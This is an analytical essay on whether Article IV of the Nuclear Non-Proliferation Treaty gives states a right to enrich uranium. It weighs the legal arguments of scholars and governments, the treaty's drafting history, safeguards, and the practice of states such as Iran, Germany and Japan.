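China supports the right to peaceful use without saying that the right includes enrichment. The *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls peaceful use an inalienable right of all countries and condemns the American strikes on Iran's safeguarded facilities. It does not mention enrichment, and neither did China's delegate when he spoke in the committee on peaceful uses. The paper also says that no state should carry out proliferation "under the pretext of the peaceful uses of nuclear energy".

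China uses Japan as its example. The paper calls for stricter international supervision of Japan's nuclear activities because of a "severe imbalance between supply and demand of nuclear materials" there. This is close to the Western complaint about Iran, that a non-nuclear-weapon state holds more weapon-usable material than its civilian programme needs. China is therefore unlikely to want a rule that lets a state answer every objection to its nuclear activities by accepting safeguards.

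Russia's position is harder to classify. *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon 'inalienable right'* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov rejected an American call for Iran to give up its nuclear programme, which he called Iran's inalienable right. This goes further than China's statements because enrichment is the most disputed part of that programme. But it defends the programme in general and doesn't explain how Article IV covers enrichment.

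Both governments have also supported alternatives to national enrichment. In May 2008 they joined the other three nuclear-weapon states in a statement, which Joyner quotes, that encouraged guaranteed fuel services as "a viable alternative to the indigenous development of enrichment and reprocessing". A state can recommend an alternative without denying the right, so the statement doesn't show that either government reads Article IV restrictively. But NAM and Iran cannot cite these texts as clear support from either government for a legal right to enrich.

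### Joyner's reading of the treaty

Diplomats often describe the NPT as having three pillars: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. In the Carnegie debate, Joyner argued that the treaty's diplomatic history shows that the three are linked and "presumptively equal". His opponent, Christopher Ford, saw non-proliferation as the treaty's core. The ranking matters because interpreters have to consider the treaty's object and purpose. The reason for reading "production" narrowly is much weaker if peaceful use ranks equally with non-proliferation than if non-proliferation comes first.

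Joyner's main evidence is the bargain that produced the treaty. Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspection, and in return they demanded Article IV and the promise of disarmament in Article VI. In the 1960s many governments expected nuclear energy to meet the world's growing need for power, so a protected right to it was a large part of what these states received. This fits the drafting history, in which the co-chairs added the article only under pressure. If peaceful use ranks equally with non-proliferation, an interpreter may not resolve every doubt in favour of non-proliferation, but equal rank would not prove that Article IV covers enrichment.

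Joyner reads "in conformity with Articles I and II" as meaning "as limited by" those articles, rather than as a condition for keeping the right. On his reading, the right ends where the manufacture of weapons begins, but a state that violates Article II does not automatically lose protection for its other, peaceful activities. He adds that the right is "certainly not an absolute or unqualified right", which differs from what Iran told the conference in 2026.

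Joyner's 2016 article discusses only briefly whether the right covers enrichment. He finds Iran's view more persuasive because a right to produce nuclear energy would, on a plain reading, appear to include every step needed to produce it. He acknowledges that others disagree, then assumes the point for the rest of his analysis, and most of the article is about what would follow from it.

### What "inalienable" can mean for a state

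Pandey notes that philosophers have disputed whether even the right to life is inalienable in the ordinary sense. The word is even odder when applied to a state's right, because states make treaties by giving up freedoms. Non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the freedom to build nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT.

Lawyers connect language like Article IV's "inalienable right" to the doctrine of the fundamental rights of states, which holds that states have certain basic rights simply because they are states, much as people have human rights. Joyner and Roscini trace the doctrine through several texts. In the Montevideo Convention of 1933, twenty American states, including the United States, agreed that such rights "are not susceptible of being affected in any manner whatsoever". The UN Charter calls self-defence an "inherent right". In 1949 the UN's International Law Commission drafted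 a declaration listing four rights and ten duties of states, but the General Assembly considered it for two years and never adopted it. The Assembly was more willing to endorse such rights after decolonisation. It declared in 1970 that every state has an "inalienable right" to choose its own political and economic system, and in 1973 it also called sovereignty over natural resources inalienable. Article IV dates from the same period, when newly independent states were using this vocabulary to protect themselves from stronger ones.

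Joyner argues that the governments behind these texts meant to create real legal rules. He admits that the negotiating records contain very little on this, and relies instead on the long history of the idea. Other contributors to the same issue are more sceptical. Stephen Neff finds no principled limit on how far international law can restrict the freedom of states, and Antonios Tzanakopoulos regards talk of fundamental rights as at best "an argumentative practice" or "a narrative of resistance".

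Even if the doctrine is sound, it gives the word "inalienable" less force than Iran needs. Taken literally, the word would prevent a state from renouncing enrichment. NAM evidently does not want that, because its 2019 paper says states may develop a full fuel cycle "if they so decide".

Marco Roscini's article on self-defence suggests a more workable meaning of "inalienable". He argues that a state cannot give away its right to self-defence but can accept limits on exercising it, as long as these do not amount to losing the right. Applied to nuclear energy, this would allow a state to agree to cap or pause enrichment and still hold the right when the agreement ends. The comparison is imperfect because Roscini bases his conclusion on the role of self-defence in preserving the state, and Joyner concedes that nuclear energy "just does not sound 'fundamental' enough" to rank with self-defence.

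Joyner does not rely on the word "inalienable". He treats all rights of states as equal in rank to each other and to ordinary legal obligations, which states can change by agreement. If he is right, "inalienable" does not place the right above other law. It means only that peaceful nuclear energy is not a favour that the nuclear-weapon states granted and can withdraw.

He also argues that the right has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. His evidence is that NPT parties have repeated the text of Article IV(1) for decades without serious dissent. He raises one difficulty himself, which is that the article gives the right only to "all the Parties to the Treaty". The inclusive reading faces a greater difficulty, because governments have agreed on the text while disagreeing about whether it covers enrichment. Customary law depends on practice that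 states accept as law, and repeating a disputed phrase does not show that they accept one side's interpretation.

### Does anyone have to supply the technology?

One objection to the inclusive reading is that it would oblige exporters to sell centrifuges to anyone who asked. Some supporters of that reading do want something like this. In its statement of 4 May, NAM asked the conference to reject "any restrictions" on the exchange of equipment, materials and information required for peaceful uses. In 2024, Iran proposed that parties end all restrictions on nuclear transfers to states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

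Joyner considers a general duty to trade freely in nuclear technology "excessive", because suppliers are entitled to choose their trading partners when the goods are sensitive. He instead proposes a duty not to restrict access to lawful markets by "arbitrary or unreasonable means", and he would apply it to the supplier states' export guidelines.

Joyner derives this duty from the right itself, following the jurist Hans Kelsen, who wrote that when one person has a right to act, everyone else has a duty not to prevent it. Kelsen's claim is doubtful for a bare liberty, which puts no duty on anyone else. A state would need a separate rule to show that a refusal to sell is unlawful, and the obvious candidate is the loosely worded duty of exchange in Article IV(2).

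The objection therefore defeats a claim to other countries' technology, but not a liberty to enrich, because a state that builds its own centrifuges asks nothing of a supplier. Pandey points out that Iran's case concerns indigenous enrichment, not export controls, so Iran could lose the argument about supply and still be free to run the plants it has built.

### Does a state that breaks its safeguards duties keep the right?

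Article IV(1) does not mention the safeguards duty in Article III, and defenders of the inclusive reading can argue that the drafters left it out for a reason. On that view, a state that hides material from inspectors must correct the breach but does not lose the right. The Non-Aligned Movement adds that Article III requires safeguards to respect Article IV, and that governments should not use "interpretations in the application of safeguards" to obstruct peaceful programmes.

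Iran's wording about "allegations" is less useful once there has been a finding. The IAEA confirmed in 2003 that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, and in September 2005 its board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Goodman argues that activities under safeguards are presumed to be peaceful, and that a state loses this presumption by diverting material or working in secret. This explains why a breach matters even though Article IV(1) doesn't mention Article III. The right covers only peaceful activities, and a state that has concealed some of its activities can no longer expect others to presume that the rest are peaceful.

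The two sides also disagree about the facts. Najafi told the 2026 conference that inspectors had accounted for all of Iran's enriched uranium "up to its last gram" and had never reported a diversion. The European Union said that the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for almost a year, and so could not rule out diversion. It may be true that inspectors have never reported a diversion, but uranium they have not seen for months is not fully accounted for. The gap began around the time of the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, so it is hard to treat the lack of inspections simply as evidence of Iran's intentions.

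A finding of non-compliance can also lead to new obligations. In July 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and in December it made the demand binding. Iran replied that the Council had exceeded its powers. The usual answer is that Charter obligations prevail under Article 103 of the UN Charter. Joyner objects that Article 103 covers only conflicts between obligations, whereas Iran was relying on a right, which he believes also exists in customary law. He argues that the Council must not restrict such a right in an arbitrary, unreasonable or disproportionate way, and that a state may disregard a decision that does.

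Joyner's point about Article 103 is a fair reading of its words, but it may not help Iran much. A state is at liberty to do something only while it has no duty not to do it, and Article 25 of the Charter obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. Joyner replies that the Council must itself respect international law, citing Article 1 of the Charter. But the phrase he relies on, "in conformity with the principles of justice and international law", applies to the peaceful settlement of disputes. The same sentence mentions collective measures against threats to peace separately, without that qualification.

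Joyner does not claim to have shown that the Council's demands on Iran were arbitrary or disproportionate. He says an international court should ideally apply the test to the facts, but that since one probably won't, the task falls to "the analyst".

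## What is the case that the right does not include enrichment?

Those who reject Iran's claim to a right to enrich make three arguments, which support different conclusions. Some rely on the treaty's silence, since it neither grants a right to enrich nor forbids enrichment. Britain relies on the conditions in Article IV. A group of American writers relies on safeguards, arguing that Article IV cannot protect an activity that inspectors cannot monitor reliably, or one that makes no sense for civilian purposes. Only the safeguards argument would deny the right to a state that has kept all its promises.

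### The argument from silence

Perkovich, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, finds in *Defining Iran's Nuclear Rights* (2006) that the NPT neither explicitly grants a right to possess enrichment technology nor specifically prohibits it. Governments have worked out the rules for handling the technology through negotiation and custom. Their rights to nuclear energy depend on their promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In August 2006 the IAEA could not verify that Iran's programme was peaceful. Perkovich concludes that Iran had lost full enjoyment of its nuclear rights, "at least temporarily", and calls this a problem of enforcement, not of rights.

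Reading the treaty as silent on enrichment does not mean that it forbids Iran to enrich. Perkovich expected later negotiations to cover the conditions under which Iran could enrich uranium, which would make little sense if the treaty prohibited it. Goodman, who also finds the treaty silent, adds that Articles I, II and III, not Article IV, determine whether a state may carry out a particular fuel-cycle activity. On this view, a compliant state is free to enrich, although nobody has to help it.

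The most detailed official version of the argument is *NPT Article IV* (Ford, 2005), a speech by a senior US State Department official to that year's review conference. Ford said the treaty is "silent" on whether a state that keeps its promises also has a right to the full fuel cycle. Much of the speech was about supply. Ford argued that the words "fullest possible exchange" imply that cooperation may be limited, so suppliers must consider whether a transfer would help to spread weapons, and no party has a right to receive any particular technology. He added that Article IV does not protect violators from the consequences of their breach, including measures against their nuclear programmes. He concluded that export controls, sanctions and efforts to restrict the spread of enrichment are all consistent with the article.

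These points justify refusing to sell centrifuges and punishing states that break the treaty, but they don't show that a compliant state breaks the treaty by building its own centrifuges. Ford may have wanted to go further. Sokolski told a congressional hearing in 2006 that he thought Ford had wanted to say that countries have no right to develop enrichment even by themselves, "but that was not approved". The testimony is included in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010), a collection Sokolski edited. In a chapter of the same book, Ford recalls that the State Department's lawyers refused in 2007 to let him make similar points even in an essay labelled as his personal views.

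American officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the treaty includes a right to enrich. In 2004 John Bolton, an under secretary of state, said that it "provides no right to such sensitive fuel cycle technologies". In 2007 the Department of Energy wrote that all the treaty's signatories "retain the right to pursue enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes". The leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called this a mistake and asked the State Department to clarify. Four months later the State Department restated its policy against transferring the technology but did not answer the legal question.

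Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, admit that senior officials in both the George W. Bush and Obama administrations conceded the right, but they consider the concession a mistake. The American position has since hardened. According to Sokolski's *Getting Iran’s right to enrich wrong*, the US representative Christopher Yeaw told the 2026 review conference that Iran's right to enrich was "imaginary". That is a much stronger claim than Ford's "silent". If Yeaw meant that a compliant state may not enrich at all, he was contradicting William Foster's 1968 testimony to the Senate.

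### The argument from conditions

In its exchange with Iran at the 2026 review conference, Britain relied on the wording of Article IV. The transcript in *Main Committee III* (United Nations, 2026) shows that its delegate accepted that the article acknowledges an inalienable right. But she argued that because this right depends on conformity with Articles I and II, it brings no "automatic entitlement to sensitive fuel cycle technologies", and that the NPT confers no "standalone right" to enrichment or reprocessing. She denied that this narrows the article and asked for the conference's final document to reflect it. The conference produced no such document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the president announced on 22 May that consensus was not possible.

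The British conclusion depends heavily on the words "automatic" and "standalone". A driver's right to use the road depends on being licensed and sober, but a licensed, sober driver still has that right. Likewise, a state that conforms with Articles I and II still has whatever right Article IV preserves. That condition also applies to every nuclear activity, yet Britain does not deny a standalone right to run power reactors. To single out enrichment, Britain needs a further premise, presumably that enrichment is too close to bomb-making for others to take a state's conformity on trust. Its delegate called the technologies "sensitive" but did not develop the point.

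Canada stated a wider condition at the same meeting. Its delegate said that every party has a right to peaceful nuclear technology, provided that it acts "in full compliance with the Treaty". Full compliance includes the safeguards duty in Article III. She was defending export controls against draft language that called for an end to "undue constraints", and she did not mention enrichment.

The obvious reply to Canada is that Article IV mentions Articles I and II but not Article III. Ford acknowledges this difficulty and asks whether a state with no weapons programme could refuse all inspections and still keep its right. He thinks this would be an odd result but finds little in the text of Article IV to exclude it.

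Robert Zarate, a researcher at Sokolski's Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, tries to fill the gap by arguing that conformity with Articles I and II implies conformity with Article III, since safeguards exist to verify that states keep their promises under the treaty. He also points out that the final document of the 2000 review conference referred to conformity with "articles I, II and III", and that the Non-Aligned Movement did the same at its 2006 summit. The movement's statement is hard to reconcile with any member's claim now that the right has no conditions.

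But this answer is incomplete, because a conference document cannot add a word to a treaty. Norman Wulf, who led the American delegation in 2000, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Misinterpreting the NPT* that such documents are solemn political commitments without the force of law. The omission of Article III may still matter less than it seems, because a state that refuses inspection breaks Article III whether or not it loses its rights under Article IV, and its refusal is also evidence about whether its purpose is peaceful.

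The condition that peaceful use be "in conformity with Articles I and II" has more force against a state that has tried to build a bomb. In his debate with Joyner at Carnegie, Ford rejected the view that states may do whatever the treaty does not prohibit. He said that by accepting this condition, non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the ability to claim peaceful-use rights while violating those articles. In his 2010 chapter he applies this to Iran, which acquired its centrifuge technology from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan as part of what Ford considers a secret weapons programme. He asks whether such a state could recover its right by promising to use the same machines peacefully, or would first have to give them up, as a court may order someone to surrender the profits of a fraud. Article IV does not settle this question, and neither answer would affect states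 that never had a weapons programme.

### The argument from safeguards

A stronger argument begins with the claim that Articles I and II prohibit more than finished bombs. Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, made this claim in a 1979 report for the US arms control agency. He described the NPT as "a treaty against proliferation, not for nuclear development", and argued that supplying a state with material only days or hours from being ready for a bomb would be assistance that Article I forbids, whatever the parties called it.

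Zarate applies this idea to all of Article IV and argues that the right has three qualifications. He bases the first on the words "without discrimination". The preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties, and Foster told the drafting committee in August 1967 that Article IV elaborated this principle. Zarate infers that suppliers may deny a state a technology as long as it receives the benefits in some other way. On this reading, a state that can buy reactor fuel would have no grounds to complain if suppliers refused it an enrichment plant. He adds that, because the preamble refers to benefits, the right covers fuel-making only if it is economically beneficial.

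This is a surprising use of "without discrimination", which would ordinarily protect a state from being denied what others have. The article also protects "research, production and use", a longer list than the preamble's "benefits", so the drafters may have been adding to the preamble's principle. The test of economic sense has even less support in the text. The preamble affirms that benefits should be available to everyone, but it doesn't require every activity to pay for itself. Ford, who agrees with Zarate on much else, thinks states presumably keep the right to waste their money on nuclear projects that pose no danger. He would treat poor economics as evidence about a government's intentions, but not as decisive evidence.

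Zarate's second qualification is conformity with Articles I and II. He takes it to exclude both the bomb and any technology that could help a non-nuclear-weapon state make one. That stretches Article II, because the co-chairs had dropped any mention of preparation for manufacture from it, and it conflicts with Foster's Senate testimony. As Ford points out, Article I binds only the nuclear-weapon states, so it is a poor basis for a general ban on what other states may build.

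Zarate has some support in the negotiating record. In March 1966 Burma's delegate told the committee that a promise not to make nuclear weapons "would in effect mean forgoing the production of fissionable material". Few statements from the negotiations express the restrictive reading so directly. Zarate also cites a British statement from 1962 that effective control must concentrate on fissile material, and Alva Myrdal's February 1966 speech about the steps that lead to a bomb. But all three delegates spoke before the co-chairs wrote Article IV, and the final text doesn't ban the production of fissionable material. Ford adds that apparently nobody contradicted Switzerland when it later said it understood that civil enrichment would be allowed.

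Sokolski concludes more from this evidence than it supports. He writes that several developing nations sought amendments in 1967 to guarantee access to the entire fuel cycle, and that the Swedish, British and Burmese delegates explained why these failed. But the statements Zarate quotes from those delegations date from 1962 and 1966, so they cannot have been replies to amendments of 1967. In the closest proposal Ford quotes, a memorandum of February 1968, Spain asked that the right to share in scientific and technical information refer to "the entire technology of reactors and fuels". Spain was asking for other countries' knowledge, so its failure to get this is weak evidence about whether a state may enrich with knowledge of its own.

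Zarate's best analogy is with peaceful nuclear explosions. The NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to have nuclear explosives even for digging canals, because nobody can distinguish such a device from a bomb. In return, Article V promises them any benefits of such explosions at low cost, while the nuclear-weapon states keep the devices. Poland's delegate told the committee in January 1968 that nobody was disputing the right to conduct peaceful explosions, only the procedure for sharing their benefits. The benefits never materialised, and by 1995 no state had asked the IAEA for the service. Still, the arrangement shows that the drafters could separate the benefits of a technology from the technology itself. Zarate would treat enrichment the same way, guaranteeing states nuclear fuel rather than the technology to enrich it.

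However, the analogy also supports the opposite conclusion. When the drafters wanted to withhold nuclear explosives and share only their benefits, they wrote the prohibition into Article II and the compensation into Article V. They wrote no such prohibition or compensation for enrichment, so an interpreter who adds both by analogy is adding a bargain that the parties never made.

### Can inspectors safeguard an enrichment plant?

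Zarate's third qualification is that Article IV protects an activity only if the IAEA can safeguard it effectively. Whether enrichment meets this condition is a factual question. In a 2005 newspaper article, which Sokolski reprints, he and Perkovich argued that it does not. They also wrote outright that there is no right to make nuclear fuel, a firmer position than Perkovich took a year later. They pointed out that Britain had reported almost 30 kilograms of plutonium missing from its commercial reprocessing plant, and that Japan had reported 206 kilograms missing from a pilot reprocessing plant over 15 years and 70 kilograms from a plant making plutonium fuel. The IAEA had found all these discrepancies to be within permissible limits.

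The Japanese figure for the pilot plant works out to an accounting error of nearly 14 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA assumes a first bomb needs eight, so the accounting could miss a bomb's worth. But all the examples come from plants that handle plutonium, and the article gives no comparable figure for enrichment. Its objection to centrifuges is that operators can switch them to making weapons-grade uranium "overnight", so even a prompt alarm might come too late. Sokolski and Squassoni write that any country making nuclear fuel could make bombs within weeks or months.

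A blog post by an anonymous author, *‘Making nuclear fuel’ under the NPT* (2025), objects that Sokolski and Squassoni hold inspectors to the wrong standard. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, safeguards are supposed to detect diversion in time and deter it through the risk of detection, not make it physically impossible. The author also maintains that the chance of detection is adequate, but offers no data. The agreement supports the point about the standard, but Sokolski and Squassoni can answer that Article III describes safeguards as having "a view to preventing diversion", and that detection can't prevent diversion if it leaves no time to act.

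Ford bases his case on this problem of time. He takes the idea from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. The report called for warnings early enough for other nations to respond. Whether a warning comes early enough therefore depends on how fast governments respond as well as how fast inspectors detect a violation. The IAEA's board took about three years after the discovery of Iran's secret programme to report it to the Security Council, and Ford doubts that any technical system could give that much warning. The risk of too little warning is a good reason to worry about enrichment, but it would make a strange legal test, because a state's rights would shrink whenever other governments became slower to act.

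The 1946 report also creates a difficulty for those who rely on it. It concluded that inspection could never make nationally owned fuel plants safe, and it proposed international ownership instead. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan based on the report. The NPT then adopted national ownership with inspection, which Wohlstetter described as exactly the scheme the report had found unworkable. The parties may have been unwise to accept it, but they did, so an interpreter can't easily read the rejected plan back into Article IV.

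In *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?*, Goldston (2025) of Princeton University reaches a more permissive answer. He notes that most IAEA member states think Article IV implies a right to enrich. He thinks it is "very difficult" to verify that enrichment is exclusively peaceful, but that Article III requires verification. He proposes adapting the limits and monitoring procedures of the JCPOA, the 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers that capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67%. With these in place, he writes, it may be possible for all states to enrich on a commercial scale while meeting their NPT obligations more fully.

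If Goldston is right, the argument from safeguards supports regulating enrichment rather than excluding it from the right. A plant limited to reactor fuel and closely monitored could pass Zarate's test for safeguards, even if the same plant without those limits would fail. But the NPT does not itself cap enrichment, so states would have to agree to a cap.

### How far the argument from safeguards reaches

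Taken strictly, the argument that nobody can safeguard enrichment would mean that Article IV protects the enrichment plants already operating in Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil no more than it protects Iran's. Ford recognises this and mentions Japan's plutonium facilities as an example.

Sokolski has answered the problem in different ways. In 2006 he told Congress that the United States should not make its past mistakes "hereditary" by exempting existing activities in non-nuclear-weapon states. In 2026 he proposed only that NPT members refuse to help any *additional* states enrich or reprocess. The later proposal is more practical, but it's an export policy and doesn't depend on how Article IV is read.

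Ford's 2005 speech included a similar proposal from President Bush to transfer enrichment technology only to compliant states that already had full-scale plants. Ford assured the conference that compliant states would face no discrimination, "real or imagined". A government without such a plant could reasonably disagree, since the rule would treat compliant states differently depending on whether they already had one.

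Ford makes the most careful version of the argument in a 2010 chapter, where he claims less than Sokolski does. He accepts that his interpretation and Iran's are both "legally available" for the most part, but argues that his is better. He finds it more natural to read vague language drafted by a committee as avoiding a dispute than as imposing a sharp prohibition. He reads Article IV as a strong commitment to sharing the benefits of nuclear energy that leaves access to each technology to be decided case by case, with the risks in mind. On his website, New Paradigms Forum, he also argues from the wording that the article protects the research, production and use of nuclear energy itself, not of any technology for producing it.

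This version avoids most of the objections to Zarate, but it doesn't support the conclusion that some of its supporters want. If the treaty contains neither a right to enrich nor a ban on enriching, suppliers may refuse to sell and other governments may press a state to stop, but they cannot say that a state breaks the NPT merely by enriching under safeguards with its own equipment. Ford nevertheless writes that his interpretation would not permit even indigenous development where the proliferation risk is significant. He has turned the question into one of policy, so it is hard to see where that prohibition comes from.

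### Who decides whether a purpose is peaceful?

Article IV protects only peaceful purposes, so the restrictive reading could prevail against a particular programme that turned out not to be peaceful, even without a special rule about enrichment. The easiest way to judge a programme's purpose is to accept what the government declares. A commentary carried by Energy Central in May 2026 says the standard approach is to accept a programme if the state calls it peaceful, it has a civilian purpose and it is under some form of inspection. But a government planning a bomb would make the same declaration, and an honest government may be replaced. Sokolski points out that Iran expelled American nuclear personnel after the 1979 revolution, and that a reactor may run for 80 years.

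Another method is to look for evidence of work on weapons. This was the approach Foster described to the Senate in 1968. Ford gave the 2005 conference a list of warning signs:

- undeclared nuclear facilities
- secret purchasing through front companies or with forged documents
- security beyond what a civil plant needs
- a pattern of safeguards violations that looks deliberate
- systematic efforts to deceive inspectors
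- a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes and a great deal for weapons

Most of these signs are things a government does in addition to enriching, so a state can enrich without showing any of them. This method stays closest to the treaty because it tests whether a state is doing what Article II forbids. But there may be no weapons work to find until the last few months before a bomb is ready. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied India's path to its 1974 nuclear test, described how a government can adopt one programme after another that shortens the time needed for a bomb, without announcing a decision to build one and perhaps without having made it.

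The final item on Ford's list points to a different method, which judges the programme by its design. Eldon Greenberg, whose legal memorandum on plutonium Zarate draws on, proposed that others should presume an activity serves a weapons purpose if it carries great risks, has no reasonable civilian justification and cannot be safeguarded with certainty. The United States reasoned similarly in 2005, when it cited the lack of a reasonable economic justification as one of its grounds for finding that Iran had violated Article II.

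Greenberg's presumption reverses the one Goodman describes, under which safeguarded activities count as peaceful until the state forfeits that trust. Nothing in Article IV supports reversing the burden of proof. But design can count as evidence without a presumption. Under Foster's test, for example, enrichment to 60% without a civilian use does. Enriching to 5% at a loss is much weaker evidence, since governments have many reasons for running unprofitable industries.

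These methods leave open whose judgement counts. Ford raises this question and remarks that it becomes especially pressing if Article IV contains firm rights that a state can lose and regain depending on its conduct. Suppliers can judge for themselves when they decide what to sell, because they can refuse without a finding against the buyer. Perkovich describes how safeguards breaches pass from inspectors to the IAEA's board and then to the Security Council. Those bodies can find a breach or a threat to peace, but neither finding is a ruling on what "peaceful purposes" means in Article IV.

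### Is non-proliferation the treaty's main purpose?

Supporters of the restrictive reading often appeal to the purpose of the NPT when its text does not settle the question. Sokolski and Perkovich argued in 2005 that when a contract has several possible meanings, a judge must prefer the one that best supports its "prime intent". They wrote that a treaty that let states come within days of having a bomb would be a legal cover for proliferation. Joyner denies that non-proliferation takes priority, because he thinks it ranks equally with disarmament and peaceful use.

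In the Carnegie debate, Ford answered Joyner by pointing to the treaty's origins and to the negotiators' mandate, which gave priority to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Wulf, reviewing Joyner's 2011 book on the treaty, adds that the treaty's title names only non-proliferation. Joyner treats the title as left over from the early superpower drafts, but Wulf replies that no rule of interpretation allows a reader to disregard it. Wulf also points out that Articles I and II impose flat prohibitions, whereas Articles IV and VI use softer phrases such as "facilitate", "fullest possible" and "pursue negotiations". Peaceful use must also conform with Articles I and II, which are not themselves conditional on peaceful use.

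Wulf also disputes Joyner's view that non-nuclear-weapon states accepted non-proliferation in exchange for commitments on disarmament and peaceful use. He argues that they wanted it for their own security. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and other governments worried about India. Before the 1995 conference that made the treaty permanent, a West African official told the Americans that his country was not then worried about its neighbours' nuclear ambitions, but could not be sure about the next 25 years. Wulf calls disarmament and peaceful use "icing on the cake", which seems too dismissive. He accepts that the non-nuclear-weapon states had the articles on both added, and Joyner is right that the treaty might not exist without them.

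Wulf and Ford have the stronger argument about which purpose came first, but this matters less for enrichment than either side suggests. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty's purpose guides the reading of its words. It can decide between two plausible meanings of "production", but it can't create a prohibition that the parties left out. Wulf himself does not use the treaty's purpose to exclude enrichment. He describes Article IV(1) as an ordinary savings clause and uses the purpose mainly to defend suppliers who attach conditions to their exports.

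Ford also appeals to abuse of rights, a doctrine in many civil-law systems that forbids using a right to destroy the system that protects it. The European Court of Human Rights applied the idea in 1961 to people who invoke human rights for acts "aimed at destroying" those same rights. The doctrine would cover a government that cites Article IV while secretly building a bomb, but not one that enriches for its own reactors, because that government isn't trying to destroy the treaty, even if its example weakens it.

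### The comparison with nuclear sharing

The appeal to purpose is also awkward for NATO governments, because they rely on the treaty's wording to defend nuclear sharing. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several allied countries in Europe, whose own aircraft would deliver them in a war. The allies argue that American forces keep control of the bombs in peacetime, so there is no transfer of weapons or control, which Articles I and II forbid. They also argue that no article prohibits stationing weapons on an ally's territory. Iran rejects this defence, and according to the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2026), its ambassador Reza Najafi listed nuclear sharing among the West's violations at the review conference in April.

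If a state may do whatever Articles I and II do not expressly forbid, then NATO may station nuclear bombs in Germany and a non-nuclear-weapon state may enrich uranium under safeguards. If the treaty's purpose extends the prohibitions beyond their wording, both practices become doubtful. A government that reads the articles literally for its own alliance and broadly for Iran needs to explain the difference. It could say that "transfer" and "control" are fairly definite terms, while "peaceful purposes" requires judging intentions. That distinction is fair, but it supports examining each enrichment programme on its facts rather than excluding enrichment as such.

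Inconsistency on the allies' part wouldn't prove the inclusive reading correct, since they could be wrong about nuclear sharing and right about enrichment. Iran faces the same charge in reverse, because it relies on the purpose of Articles I and II when it condemns nuclear sharing but on the treaty's literal text when it points out that there is no ceiling on enrichment.

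## Does the practice of states settle the meaning?

The conduct of governments since 1968 does not settle whether Article IV covers enrichment. The claim that the NPT forbids enrichment even under safeguards is hard to defend, however, because several non-nuclear-weapon states have enriched uranium under inspection for decades. Over the same period, the states that own the technology have tightened their rules for selling it. Each side can therefore cite conduct in its favour, and how much that conduct proves depends on a legal test.

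### When practice counts as agreement

Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what a treaty means. The International Law Commission (2018), the UN's body of legal experts, adopted thirteen conclusions on this subject after ten years of work. The General Assembly took note of them that December and annexed them to a resolution. The conclusions aren't binding, but they explain rules that already bind states as customary law.

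The conclusions in the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) set a demanding standard for agreement on what a treaty means. The parties must share an understanding that they "are aware of and accept". They must also have taken a position on the treaty's meaning, and a merely practical arrangement does not count as one. Two neighbours who dispute a boundary can share the cost of a temporary fence without agreeing where the boundary runs.

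Interpreters must consider practice that meets this standard together with the treaty's context. Conduct by only some of the parties is weaker evidence, which interpreters may consult under Article 32, along with the negotiating record. Practice of either kind carries more weight when it is clear, specific and repeated. The acts of any branch of government can count as practice, while the views of think tanks and campaign groups may only help interpreters assess what governments did.

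Most of the NPT's 191 parties have never enriched uranium or sold the means to do it, so whether state practice settles the treaty's meaning depends heavily on how to treat their silence. The Commission concluded that silence may amount to acceptance "when the circumstances call for some reaction". A landlord who says nothing while her tenant repaints the hall has probably accepted it if the lease forbids repainting, but her silence means very little if the lease leaves the colour to the tenant.

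### States that enrich under safeguards

These are the main non-nuclear-weapon states that have enriched uranium under safeguards:

| State | Joined the NPT | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1975 | Plants at Almelo since the early 1970s |
| Germany | 1975 (as West Germany) | Plant at Gronau since 1985 |
| Japan | 1976 | Pilot plant from 1979; commercial plant at Rokkasho since 1992 |
| Argentina | 1995 | Announced its plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1983; has run it intermittently |
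| Brazil | 1998 | Announced that it could enrich in 1987; plant at Resende since 2006 |
| Iran | 1970 | Began enriching at Natanz in 2006 |

On 4 March 1970, one day before the NPT entered into force, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo with Britain, a nuclear-weapon state, to set up a joint centrifuge programme. Britain had already ratified the NPT, so it can hardly have believed that the treaty barred its two partners from enriching uranium. Britain's 2026 statement that there is no "automatic entitlement" to the technology is compatible with this history, because Britain chose whom to work with.

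Argentina and Brazil learned to enrich uranium before they joined the NPT, and they kept their plants when they joined. A state doesn't need the other parties' approval to join, so nobody had to vote on whether the plants were acceptable. But any government that thought enrichment was incompatible with the treaty had an obvious occasion to object when each country joined.

The lack of any general protest against safeguarded enrichment plants, such as those in Germany and Japan, is fairly good evidence that states are at liberty to enrich. A government that believed these plants violated Article II would have had strong reason to protest, since it would have regarded them as steps towards a bomb. But a government that believed only that no state is *entitled* to enrichment had no reason to protest when a state built its own plant, so its silence does not show that it accepted a duty to help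 that state or leave it alone.

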